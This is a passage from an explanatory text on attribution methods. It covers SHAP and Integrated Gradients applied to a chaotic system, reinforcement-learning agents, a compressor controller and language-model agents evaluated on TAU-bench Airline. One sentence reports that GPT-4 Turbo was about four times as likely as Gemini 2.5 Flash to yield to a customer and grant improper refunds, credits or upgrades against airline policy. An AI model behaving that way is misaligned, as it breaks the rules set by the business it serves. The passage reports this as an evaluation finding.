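These attributions are correct and tiny, but about one time unit later, the first state will have moved into the positive lobe and the second into the negative one. The equations don't change when x and y both switch signs, so the two trajectories remain mirror images. The signs of the attributions indicate which lobe comes next, but their sizes don't reflect how much depends on them, and the attributions don't show how many times the state will circle before it crosses again.

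Higgs and colleagues' network predicts the state 0.25 time units ahead, not the rate of change. After this short step, the two trajectories above are less than 0.01 apart in x. The plain gradient was largest between the lobes, mainly for y and then x, which correctly shows that small changes there can send the state into the other lobe. Integrated Gradients, with the average state as the baseline, gave all three variables little importance in that region. The averages of x and y are close to zero because the lobes are symmetrical. Near the crossing, x and y are also close to zero, so they get little credit, like black pixels with a black baseline, even though the future is least certain there.

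The baseline again determined much of the result. When Higgs and colleagues used a state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigned almost no importance to states near that edge and increasing importance to states closer to the right lobe. When they used real states close to the one being explained as the baseline for SHAP, its scores resembled the gradient and were high near the crossing.

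Higgs and colleagues derived their reference attributions by replacing the network's gradients in the methods' formulas with the exact derivatives of the system. This produced separate references for the plain gradient, for methods that multiply the gradient by the input, and for methods with a chosen baseline, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Each kind of method matched its own reference best. For the two kinds of attribution method, the signs of the scores agreed with their own reference in 90% to 100% of cases and with the other kind's reference in 65% to 76%. The gap was larger for the sizes of the scores, which had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with their own reference, excluding one variant of LRP, and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other's. The methods therefore recovered what their formulas define, so two of them can disagree without either having failed.

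The references also suggest why the network's attributions could be worst where its forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow deep inside a lobe, so a network can forecast well there even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities. Near the crossing, where small errors grow quickly, its forecasts were somewhat worse but its sensitivities were closer to the true ones.

### Gradients over a longer run

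To explain a crossing several time units ahead, an analyst would have to unroll the system, as with the credit-limit loop. This means feeding each forecast back into the network as its next input, then attributing the state after many steps to the initial state. In the loop, the slope grew from 1 to 2.44 over four cuts. In the Lorenz system, small differences grow by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit on average, or by a factor of more than 70 million over 20 time units.

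*Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) demonstrates this growth in a neural network trained on the Lorenz system, and attributes it to the system's dynamics rather than the numerical method. Integrated Gradients would remain complete in theory, because the smooth equations produce no jumps. In practice, the gradients would vary so much along the path that summing them accurately would take a huge number of steps.

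A gradient of this kind can correctly measure something that nobody wants to know. *Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Systems using Unstable Periodic Orbits* (2017) examines how the average of z depends on ρ. Carrying the gradient backwards through a long run gave a sensitivity of about 3,018, which would mean that raising ρ by 0.01 raises the average by about 30. A method that accounted for the chosen trajectory repeating itself gave 1.018. The simplest check, which is to change ρ slightly, run the system for a long time and compare the averages, gives about 1.

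## A reinforcement learning agent: explaining actions versus explaining results

In the credit-limit loop, the scoring model affected its own later inputs, though nobody intended it to. Developers train reinforcement learning agents to do this. At each step the agent observes a state, such as its position on a map, and chooses an action, such as a move north. The environment then supplies a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the run. (Some agents give less weight to later rewards, but in the small grid worlds below, all rewards count equally.) Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the average return over many runs. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state.

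An analyst who applies Shapley values to such an agent has to choose which number to explain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that earlier studies had explained the agent's choices or its estimates, but not its performance. In their extended 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues distinguish behaviour (the probability of an action), outcomes (the expected return) and predictions (the estimate of that return). They call the framework Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL).

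The introductory example is a car that follows road signs, each of which shows a direction and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right, and the car turns right. A left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route. The arrow therefore explains the turn but makes no difference to the length of the journey, so its outcome score is zero. The distance on the sign does not affect the turn, but it helps predict how much of the journey remains.

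### What it means to hide a feature from an agent

All three explanations use the Shapley formula from the credit example, with the features of the current state as the players. They differ in the coalition value v(S):

- Behaviour: v(S) is the probability that the agent would take the action if it knew only the features in S. A trained policy is generally undefined for partial inputs, as *ReShap* (2026), a newer method for explaining an agent's decisions, points out. SVERL therefore averages the policy's action probabilities over all the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
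- Outcome: v(S) is the expected return if the agent actually acts on those averaged probabilities.
- Prediction: v(S) is the average of the value estimates over the matching states. The agent's actions do not change.

SVERL averages over matching states, so, like conditional SHAP, it can give credit to a feature that the agent does not use. The car follows only the arrow, but on its route the arrow points right only where the sign says 10 miles. The probability of turning right is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 when either or both are known, so SVERL gives each feature 0.25. Beechey and colleagues accept this, partly because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, but they let users choose the marginal version instead.

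To explain outcomes, the analyst must also decide in which states the agent can't see the feature. In a local explanation, the feature is hidden only in one particular state, so the score isolates what it contributes to that decision. In a global explanation, the feature is hidden in every state, so the score combines its effects along the whole route.

### Five squares and a goal

Beechey and colleagues calculate outcome scores for a world of five squares. Two of them, here called A and B, are side by side, with B to the east. Two more squares lie north of B, and the goal is north of those. The agent never visits the fifth square. It starts in A or B with equal probability. Each action gives a reward of −1, even if the agent walks into a wall and stays where it is, and reaching the goal adds 10. The agent's policy is to go east from A and north from everywhere else. It therefore needs four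 actions from A, for a return of 6, and three from B, for a return of 7.

The features are the agent's coordinates, x and y. One trip from A and one from B together include seven visits to squares, one to A and two to each of the other three. An agent that knew neither coordinate would therefore go north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. There is a wall north of A, so the agent would need seven attempts on average to leave, and its return would be 10 − 7 − 3 = 0.

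If the agent knew only y, it could be in A or B. It visits B twice as often as A, so it would go east with probability 1/3, leave A after three attempts on average and get a return of 4. Knowing x alone is as good as knowing both, because A is the only square the agent visits in its column.

| Explanation of square A | Neither known | x only | y only | Both known | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
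| Behaviour: probability of going east | 0.14 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 7.71 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 | −1.19 | −0.52 |

The paper reports the returns in the outcome row. If the agent's estimates are accurate, the scores in the other two rows follow from the paper's definitions and the number of visits.

For the decision to go east, x matters eight times as much as y, but for the return it matters only twice as much. These ratios differ because the agent can repeat its mistake. Raising the probability of going east from 1/7 to 1/3 avoids four wasted actions on average, whereas raising it from 1/3 to 1 avoids two. The behaviour scores count every percentage point equally. If the sensor for x failed in A, the sensor for y would raise the return by 4 points, but an engineer who saw only the behaviour scores might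 conclude that the sensor for y hardly matters there.

The predictions have the opposite sign. Learning that the agent is in A lowers the estimate of its return, because A is the square furthest from the goal. The same information raises the return the agent actually gets, because without it the agent would keep walking into the wall.

In B, the agent does worse knowing only y than knowing neither coordinate. With neither, it goes north, which is correct, with probability 6/7. If it knows only y, it can't tell whether it is in A or B, and the probability falls to 2/3. The local outcome scores in B are 0.33 for x and −0.17 for y. In a global explanation of the same square, the score of y is zero, because knowing y rather than nothing adds a third of an action on average in B but removes a sixth of an action in each of the two squares further north.

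Averaging the local scores over a long run is useless for summarising behaviour or predictions. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's scores for these average exactly zero over the states the agent visits, because the baseline is itself the average, as with the average flat in the rent model. Outcome scores need not average zero, but the paper leaves open what their average would mean.

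### Mistakes that cost different amounts

Scores for the best action also don't show which mistake the agent would make instead. Beechey and colleagues demonstrate this in another small world, where the best action is north, east or west depending on the square. In one square where the agent should go north, x and y contribute equally to the probability of going north, but y contributes more to the return, because seeing x without y makes the agent more likely to go west, the worst action there. Computing behaviour scores for every action would reveal the shift towards west, but not how much a move west lowers the return.

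A second square in the same world has a similar discrepancy. There, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, yet both contribute equally to the return, because x also makes the worst action more likely. In both squares, the behaviour scores would mislead someone choosing which sensor to repair first.

### Why SHAP on value estimates does not explain performance

Several studies from 2020 and 2021, on emergency control of power grids and on traffic signals, applied SHAP to an agent's value function, which estimates how well the agent will do. Beechey and colleagues use a world of four squares to show what goes wrong when this method is used to explain performance. The squares form two rows of two, with goals to the north, and the best action in every square is north. The return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row.

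The average estimate is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the estimate to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y gets a score of −0.5. But the agent would go north even without knowing y, and its return from the bottom row would still be 8, so the outcome score of y is zero.

Tic-tac-toe produces the opposite error. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimate is zero in every position, and SHAP scores every square zero. In the position Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent is about to complete a line, and the agent must block or lose. The two squares the opponent has marked get the highest outcome scores, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

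Both errors occur because the value function estimates the return of an agent that sees every feature. The agent still sees a feature that is hidden from the estimate, so the calculation leaves out the worse decisions the agent would make without that feature.

The 2023 paper concludes that such explanations have no relation to an agent's performance or behaviour. A dice game in the 2025 version suggests that this is too strong. The agent can re-roll one or both of two dice, and it gets a reward if the final total is at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. In every state, a die lowers the estimated return exactly when the policy re-rolls it. With a 3 and a 6, for example, the scores are −0.22 and 0.23. In the world of four squares, too, y lowers the estimate and the agent's next move changes y. Prediction scores can thus indicate which features are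 worth changing, but the agent does not necessarily need to see those features.

### SHAP over time in a compressed-air system

Most practical work explains behaviour, which is easier than explaining outcomes and can still be useful. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply a tool factory. The agent observes the air pressure, each compressor's current output and a forecast of demand up to 25 seconds ahead. Electricity costs, excess pressure and switching the compressors on and off too often all reduce its reward.

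The agent trained in a simulation based on about two weeks of factory measurements. On the recorded demand of one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller had, kept the average pressure lower and stayed below the 8-bar limit.

Bezold and colleagues applied SHAP to the sum of the agent's control outputs. Pressure usually had the largest scores, followed by the first value of the demand forecast. Low pressure and high expected demand pushed the output up, while high pressure and low expected demand pushed it down. The engineers checked this at the edges of the operating range as well as in the middle. They learned that the controller reacts in the right direction and prepares for expected demand. If training had produced a controller that raised the output at high pressure, the SHAP charts would probably have shown it.

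They also calculated SHAP values at every time step and plotted them below the changing input. In one plot, demand rises and falls while pressure stays constant. The forecast's scores follow demand and become negative when demand is low. In the other plot, pressure changes while demand stays constant.

The study describes these as scores along closed-loop control trajectories, but the engineers designed both sequences in advance and held the remaining inputs fixed. In a real tank, a controller that reacted too weakly to rising demand would let the pressure fall, and the lower pressure would influence its next decision. The plots show how the policy responds to prepared inputs, but not how its actions affect its later inputs. The SHAP values also cover only the current inputs, although the agent's network contains an LSTM, which carries information over from earlier steps.

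The scores also do not explain the 4% saving. The pressure curves suggest that it came from avoiding unnecessary pressure, but that finding did not come from SHAP. Bezold and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the low scores of the compressor levels mean that these inputs have little effect. An outcome explanation could answer part of this question. The engineers would hide the compressor levels from the agent, simulate the day again with the study's existing simulator, and compare the energy costs and penalties. With five forecast values, the agent has nine inputs and so 512 coalitions, but grouping the inputs into pressure, forecast and compressor levels would reduce these to eight.

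As a further check, the engineers explained an agent after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the level of one compressor as the most important input, ahead of pressure. The engineers conclude that attributions are informative only once an agent performs reasonably well. A better conclusion might be that SHAP correctly described a bad controller, which is what a developer would want from it. According to SHAP, the fully trained agent in the same configuration also relied more on that compressor's level than on the first forecast value, so an odd ranking is not a reliable sign of poor training.

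More generally, people can find a plausible story for almost any set of scores. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained a simulated taxi that had to pick up a passenger. They reported that the feature y contributed more to the return than x, and reasoned that a taxi that knew x but not y might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong place and be penalized. This reasoning seemed to fit the scores, but in the 2025 version they disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two, and that x contributed more. They maintain that the original reasoning was not entirely wrong, since it described some of the coalitions.

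They handled a similar explanation better in Minesweeper, where unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. They suspected that seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it, so they computed behaviour scores for opening each square. These scores were positive, as they expected. Engineers who explain a controller could do the same and test their explanation of a score.

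### What outcome attribution costs

Computing an outcome score requires knowing what return the agent gets when it acts without some of its inputs. Normal operating records rarely include this, so the analyst needs a simulator or an experiment on the real system. In the factory, the experiment would be to run the compressors while withholding the pressure reading from the controller.

If chance affects the results, each coalition also needs many runs. For example, if the return has a standard deviation of 10 across runs, estimating a single coalition's value to within about 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 10,000 runs. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact SVERL calculations at about 20 features.

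Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation needed by training neural networks to estimate the coalition values and the scores. Explaining outcomes exactly in every state would require solving a separate problem for each combination of state and coalition. Even a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, has 13,568 such combinations. One network can learn to estimate the returns for all of them. In that game, the mean squared error of the outcome scores fell below 0.01, which still allows typical errors of up to 0.1.

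Beechey and Şimşek also tried versions of the game with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but only for behaviour scores. Each network's training stabilised after roughly a million updates. Nobody can calculate the exact scores for games of this size, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown. Data from earlier versions of the agent can replace some of the new runs, provided the data includes the states that an agent with missing inputs would reach. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help users.

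### What a score for the return still omits

An outcome score measures how much seeing a feature improves the agent's results. Rachum and colleagues point out that a feature can have a large effect on the environment and still score zero if the agent doesn't need it for its decisions. In the factory, demand determines much of the electricity bill whether or not the controller can see it. An outcome score for the forecast would show how much the controller saves by knowing demand in advance, not how much the demand costs. A manager would need a different calculation to find out why last month's bill was high.

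Some faults also can't be seen in any single decision or run. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of all requests. Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice, so explaining that one action wouldn't reveal the fault, which is how often the song is played. They propose replacing the expected return in SVERL with a number that measures the unwanted pattern, such as the average probability of playing that song, and attributing this number to the features. They have not yet implemented the idea, and anyone using it would first have to notice and define the pattern.

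Even when the return is the right thing to explain, its score combines everything that follows into a single total. The global score of zero for y in square B combined a loss in that square with offsetting gains in the next two, none of which the zero shows. In a longer run, the effect may pass through steps that look unrelated to the missing feature. Suppose the compressor agent lacks the forecast at 9:00 and lets the pressure fall too far. At 9:05 it has to start the fixed-speed compressor, which uses up that machine's switching allowance, and at 9:20 it incurs a penalty for switching it again. A local outcome score would correctly attribute the penalty to the missing forecast at 9:00, but it would not show that the extra start at 9:05 linked the two.

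## An airline service agent: SHAP compared with reading the execution log

An engineer could find the extra compressor start at 9:05 by reading the controller's log. Logs are even more informative for agents built on language models, because most of what these agents do is text. They write messages, call tools with named arguments and receive results that anyone can read. In 2026, researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto argued that explanations of agents should rely on these records more than on feature attributions, and they compared SHAP with log reading in an experiment.

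### One airline task

The experiment used TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks. According to *CAST* (2026), the agent works for a simulated airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and has 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds and cancellations.

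Suppose the customer wants to change a booking to the cheapest economy flight. The agent has to find the reservation, search for flights, compare fares and call the tool that changes the booking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) introduced HAL, a public leaderboard and logging system for agents. It reports one such run, where an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini booked business class instead.

The benchmark compares the database after the conversation with the one a reference solution would produce, so a booking in the wrong cabin counts as a failure. The grade doesn't show how the mistake happened. The search tool may have returned the wrong fares, or the agent may have misread a correct list, or picked the right flight and then entered the wrong cabin in the last tool call. These mistakes leave different traces in the log. If the search results contain the economy fare and the agent's next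 message repeats it correctly, the mistake came later.

### The argument for explaining whole systems

Zhu and colleagues published the group's thesis in January 2026. They imagine an observer who wants to know why an agent failed. The observer has a saliency map from the agent's perception component, attention weights from its reasoning and a log of its tool calls. The map scores pixels, the weights score words and the log lists actions. Because these measures are incompatible, the observer can't use them to decide whether the agent looked at the wrong thing or chose the wrong tool.

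Errors also surface late. In one example, a perception error causes a visible failure seven steps later. In systems that serve many users at once, one failed request can be hard to find among thousands of explanations from overlapping requests. Its cause may be a shortage of computing resources that isn't visible in any single decision.

Zhu and colleagues call failures of the system as a whole emergent. They also object that SHAP cannot divide credit among components, because most coalitions of components are undefined. They still consider Integrated Gradients and saliency maps, with little modification, effective for an agent's perception components.

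The credit-limit loop supports the claim about emergent failures, because its model and its rule both worked as designed. The argument from incompatible measures is weaker, because an analyst can choose a common measure. The outcome scores for reinforcement learning agents, for example, express every feature's contribution in units of return. An analyst could likewise measure a misread image and a badly chosen tool by how much each lowers the chance of completing the task, although the need for many new runs would be a serious practical obstacle.

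*Position*, a paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns the thesis into a framework called the Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack (ATLIS). Its five layers are monitoring of behaviour, analysis of the models' internal computations, translation of those computations into higher-level reasoning, analysis of coordination between agents, and checks on safety and alignment. The layers span five stages of deployment. Lightweight monitoring runs all the time, and operators start the more intensive analyses when it detects an incident.

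The framework's example is a system for referring patients to palliative care whose behaviour drifts. The monitoring layer flags the drift, the middle layers trace it to the weighting of memories and a handoff between components, and the safety layer passes the case to a clinician. The example is illustrative, with no named hospital, patient data or measured results. It shows what each layer is for, but not that the framework would find the cause of a real failure.

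### The experiment

The group's experimental evidence comes from a February 2026 study by Chaduvula and colleagues. They began with an ordinary prediction task, the kind SHAP was designed for, and trained two models to distinguish IT job advertisements from others. They then altered the inputs and checked how well the ranking of important words held up. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. As expected, the word "software" pushed predictions towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away.

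For the agents, they collected logs from the 50 airline tasks, with o4-mini as the agent's model, and from 33 web research tasks in a benchmark called AssistantBench, with GPT-4.1. OpenAI released both models in April 2025. GPT-5 then acted as a judge. It read each log without access to the outcome and decided whether the agent had violated any of six rubrics:

- Intent alignment: the agent's actions fit the stated goal.
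- Plan adherence: it keeps to a coherent plan over several steps.
- Tool correctness: its tool calls are valid and have valid parameters.
- Tool-choice accuracy: it picks the best tool for each part of the task.
- State tracking: it maintains a consistent picture of the situation from step to step.
- Error recovery: it notices failures and recovers from them.

Applying these rubrics takes judgement. The travel assistant that misread "3/4" would arguably pass on state tracking because it used the same wrong date throughout, but fail on intent alignment.

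In the airline tasks, state tracking distinguished failures from successes most clearly. The judge found state-tracking violations in 52.6% of the failed runs and 19.4% of the successful ones. Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. The 49% reduction in the probability of success reported in the abstract is the relative difference between these two rates.

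To apply SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six labels and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They computed SHAP values for the labels, and intent alignment, state tracking and tool correctness had the largest average scores. They conclude in the abstract that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably to diagnose execution-level failures" in agents, whereas rubric-based log analysis "consistently localizes behaviour breakdowns".

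### What SHAP explained

SHAP explained a function that takes six yes-or-no labels and returns a probability of success. The function does not contain the agent, its messages, its tools or the order of its steps. Because the judge had already reduced each conversation to those labels, no attribution method could have recovered the step at which a run went wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether attribution can locate an agent's failure. That test would need a function whose inputs include the steps, such as one that maps the text in the agent's context to its next action.

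We can work out the SHAP values of this regression by hand, except for the weights. As in the rent model, a label's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, here on the log-odds scale. The published rates imply that the judge flagged 16 of the 50 runs for state tracking, so the label's average is 0.32. If its weight is w and the 50 runs serve as the baseline, every flagged run gets a state-tracking score of 0.68 × w and every other run gets −0.32 × w. All 16 flagged runs, including the six that succeeded, get the same score regardless of what the agent lost track of or when.

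The average scores also depend on how common a violation is. The mean absolute score for state tracking is 0.44 × w. The judge flagged plan adherence violations in only eight runs, so with the same weight the mean for plan adherence would be 0.27 × w. A rare violation would rank lower even if it did as much damage whenever it occurred.

According to the study, violations of all three top-ranked rubrics tend to push the prediction towards failure. Yet runs with a tool-correctness violation succeeded more often (70%) than runs without one (57%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents that make these mistakes may be attempting more complex tool use. A regression can also give a label the opposite sign from the raw comparison because it adjusts for the other five labels. A developer who saw only the SHAP chart would not learn that runs with tool errors had succeeded more often.

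The study also did not compare SHAP directly with log reading. SHAP's inputs were the judge's labels, so the judge's mistakes affected its scores. The word rankings in the job advertisements measure something different, and the judge read each log only once, so there is no comparable figure for the stability of its labels. The study didn't measure how accurately faults were located. A fair comparison would take failed runs in which people had already identified the faulty step, and count how often each method found it.

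Chaduvula and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They describe the SHAP scores as correlative and acknowledge that the rubrics also mainly support correlational conclusions.

### Sixteen flagged runs

The study's success and failure counts do not match its percentages. A table lists 28 successes and 22 failures in the airline tasks, but 52.6% of 22 runs is not a whole number. All twelve airline percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, and none fits 28 and 22. The counts below assume 31 and 19.

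| Rubric | Violations in 19 failed runs | Violations in 31 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 10 (52.6%) | 6 (19.4%) |
| Intent alignment | 12 (63.2%) | 13 (41.9%) |
| Plan adherence | 4 (21.1%) | 4 (12.9%) |
| Error recovery | 13 (68.4%) | 21 (67.7%) |
| Tool-choice accuracy | 5 (26.3%) | 9 (29.0%) |
| Tool correctness | 6 (31.6%) | 14 (45.2%) |

The difference for state tracking is 33 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 56. If the 16 violations were distributed at random over the 50 runs, a split at least this improbable would occur 2.7% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But state tracking stood out among six rubrics, and the simplest correction for testing several is to multiply by six, which gives 16%. The result is a reasonable lead for further research, but chance could still explain it.

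The mismatch in the counts adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the correct counts are 28 successes and 22 failures, and the analysis counted three of the failures as successes. If the judge had flagged none of those three runs, the violation rates would be 45% for failures and 21% for successes, and the test's p-value would be 13% even before any correction. If it had flagged all three, the rates would be 59% and 11%, and the p-value would be about 0.05%.

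A more innocent explanation is that the table may have taken its accuracy from HAL's leaderboard, while the percentages came from other runs. HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* lists an accuracy of 56% for a tool-calling agent with o4-mini, which is exactly 28 out of 50. The web tasks show a similar pattern. The table lists two successes in 33 tasks, or 6%, next to an accuracy of 17.39%, the same figure as on HAL's page for *GPT-4.1 (April 2025)*. Here, partial credit for incomplete answers could also explain the gap.

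The web tasks had only two successful runs, too few to support any comparison between successes and failures. The judge found tool-choice violations in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, and the study calls this a decisive failure mode with an infinite ratio. If the 15 runs with violations were chosen at random from all 33, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was among them. The study also calls plan-adherence violations "hard blockers" in web tasks, based on a single flagged run.

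### Faults in the logs and the grades

Log analysis also depends on accurate logs. The benchmark's grader computes the correct final database by running the reference solution in the same simulated environment that the agent used. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that the environment adds the grader's actions to the list of the agent's actions. This had happened in 68% of 2,334 public airline records from HAL. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

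Chaduvula and colleagues collected their logs with HAL's software. If GPT-5 read the contaminated lists as well as the agent's own messages, it may have mistaken the grader's actions for the agent's. The two usually differ in a failed run, so the agent would seem to contradict itself, which the state-tracking rubric is meant to detect. Contamination alone could therefore produce some of the association with failure.

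Liu also found a better example of an emergent failure than the palliative-care case, because it actually happened. The benchmark grades a run only after a formal ending, such as a transfer to a human employee or a stop signal from the simulated customer. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit, and the simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal. In those runs, the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure.

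Only 51% of this agent's runs received a grade, compared with 98% for the tool-calling agent written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the general-purpose agent seemed to be 13 points less accurate over the nine models that ran with both agents. When Liu graded the remaining runs by the benchmark's own rule, its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap disappeared. (The comparison in the Vector Institute study should hardly be affected, because it used a tool-calling agent.)

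Sending a closing message is reasonable, and so is waiting for a conversation to end before grading it, so explaining either component alone would not have exposed the fault. Liu found it by comparing the logs with the grading code and then regrading the saved runs, without running any agent. This supports Zhu and colleagues' claim that some failures belong to the whole system. The system here included the simulated customer and the grader, so an analyst may have to look beyond the agent.

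Even a run that the grader did check may have the wrong grade. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had a reference solution that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They also measured reliability as the share of tasks an agent completes in all five attempts. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average for 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

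In one faulty task, the reservation and the flight database contain conflicting dates. An agent that used both could appear to have lost track of the date, and then fail for reasons beyond its control. Repeating the state-tracking analysis on only the tasks without faults would be more informative, but would leave about half as many runs.

Kirgis and colleagues also used GPT-5 as a judge, but to decide whether a flaw in the benchmark caused a failure. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks. Their manual review confirmed 23, so about a third of the flags were wrong, and GPT-5 missed two of the 25 faulty tasks. They recommend refining a rubric on example logs and then comparing the judge's labels with people's labels on new logs. GPT-5's accuracy on the six airline rubrics could be higher or lower.

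### Averages and single runs

The study's results support a distinction between explaining average performance and explaining one run. State tracking was the rubric most closely associated with failure, yet 6 of the 16 runs flagged for violating it succeeded, and 9 of the 19 failed runs didn't violate it. Knowing that state tracking matters on average wouldn't help explain any of those nine failures. A developer deciding which weakness to work on next might still find the average useful, if the pattern held up in a larger sample.

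The distinction applies to both SHAP and logs, since researchers can count labels across many logs as easily as they can average SHAP values. Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, selected 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for reliable success, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing between the models would want to know this, but could not learn it from those scores.

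SHAP can explain individual outputs, as it did for the credit applicant. In the airline experiment, however, it could only explain why the regression predicted success or failure for a run, given that run's labels. For the customer who ended up in business class, SHAP might give intent alignment a high score. The log could show whether the search had returned an economy fare and which cabin the agent then requested. This would make the customer's complaint easier to resolve, although a list of events does not establish which earlier events made the agent choose the wrong cabin.

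## Shapley values for tools and agents instead of input features

The airline log records which cabin the agent requested, but not how much the search tool or any other part of the system contributed to the result. Shapley values can measure this if the players are components of the system instead of inputs to one model. Finding the coalition value v(S) then requires running the system with only the components in S and measuring, for instance, the share of tasks it completes.

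Zhu and colleagues object that SHAP needs players that can substitute for one another, as the features of a classifier can. In a pipeline of perception, planning and action, each part needs the output of the one before, so most coalitions would be undefined or fail trivially. The system's performance would also be a product of its parts' performance instead of a sum.

### Three components that are all required

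In the extreme case, all three of a system's components are indispensable, so the coalition value is 1 for the full set and 0 for every smaller one. Whichever component joins last contributes 1, and each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. These scores satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. His proof requires a numerical value for every coalition, and that value can be 0. The lender's rule of refusing only applicants with both a late payment and high card use had the same structure, and SHAP gave each feature half.

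Trivial failures therefore don't prevent the calculation, but the result is of little use. Suppose perception works in 60% of runs, planning and action each work in 99%, and the failures are independent. The system then completes about 59% of its tasks. If removing any one part makes the system fail every time, each part's Shapley value is a third of that success rate, or 19.6 percentage points, so a developer can't tell from the values that perception is the weak part.

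Comparing each component with a perfect substitute, such as a person who types in the correct reading, shows how much each one contributes to failure. Success falls from 100% to 59% as the real components replace the perfect ones. Perception accounts for 39.6 of the 41.2 points lost, while planning and action account for 0.8 each. Performance is still a product of the components, so the equal split came from comparing each component with having no component in its place.

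The more serious part of the objection is that some coalitions are undefined. A planner that needs a description of an image cannot run without one, so the analyst has to choose a substitute. In the credit-limit loop, a similar choice about the missing score changed the model's share from half to zero.

### Replacing a component with a weaker one

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids undefined coalitions by replacing an agent's modules instead of removing them. The four modules handle planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and each is run by a language model. A module counts as present when it runs on the model under test, and as absent when it runs on Llama 3 8B, a small model that can still do the job, though badly. All 16 combinations therefore produce a result. In a robot cooperation task, switching all four modules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the reward from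 9% to 93% of the maximum. Reasoning contributed 39 percentage points of the increase, action 32, planning 11 and reflection 2.

These modules depend on one another much as Zhu and colleagues describe, yet their scores are defined and far from equal. The scores measure improvement over Llama, however, so they change with the substitute. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, they checked how often two tested models kept their order. For reasoning this happened in 92% of pairs, but for reflection in only 58%, where tossing a coin would give 50%. (They report an overall rate of 85%, although the rates for the four modules average 77%.)

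They also built mixed agents, using the scores to choose a model for each module. These agents matched or beat the best single model on six of seven tasks. The exception was mathematics, where the mixed agent solved 83.8% of the problems and Qwen2.5 32B in all four roles solved 86.6%. A module's score comes from runs in which every other module used either Llama or the same model as that module, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the module will work well with a third model.

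### Leaving out coalitions that cannot run

An analyst can also restrict the calculation to coalitions that make sense. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes a 1992 version of the Shapley value in which some players can join only after others. In the three-part pipeline, the only possible order is then perception, planning, and action. Action always joins last, so it gets the full credit of 1 and the other two get nothing. This is even more misleading than the equal split, because the system needs all three parts.

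The restriction is more useful when the dependencies allow many orders. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) applies it to skills, which are documents of rules, examples and scripts that tell an agent how to do a type of task. A rule that refers to a script can be present only if the script is. Deleting a rule also shortens the agent's prompt, which may help or harm by itself, so the paper evaluates partial skills both with the missing text deleted and with neutral filler of the same length in its place. If a rule's value is much higher with filler, its content is useful but takes up too much space, and an editor should shorten it rather than delete it.

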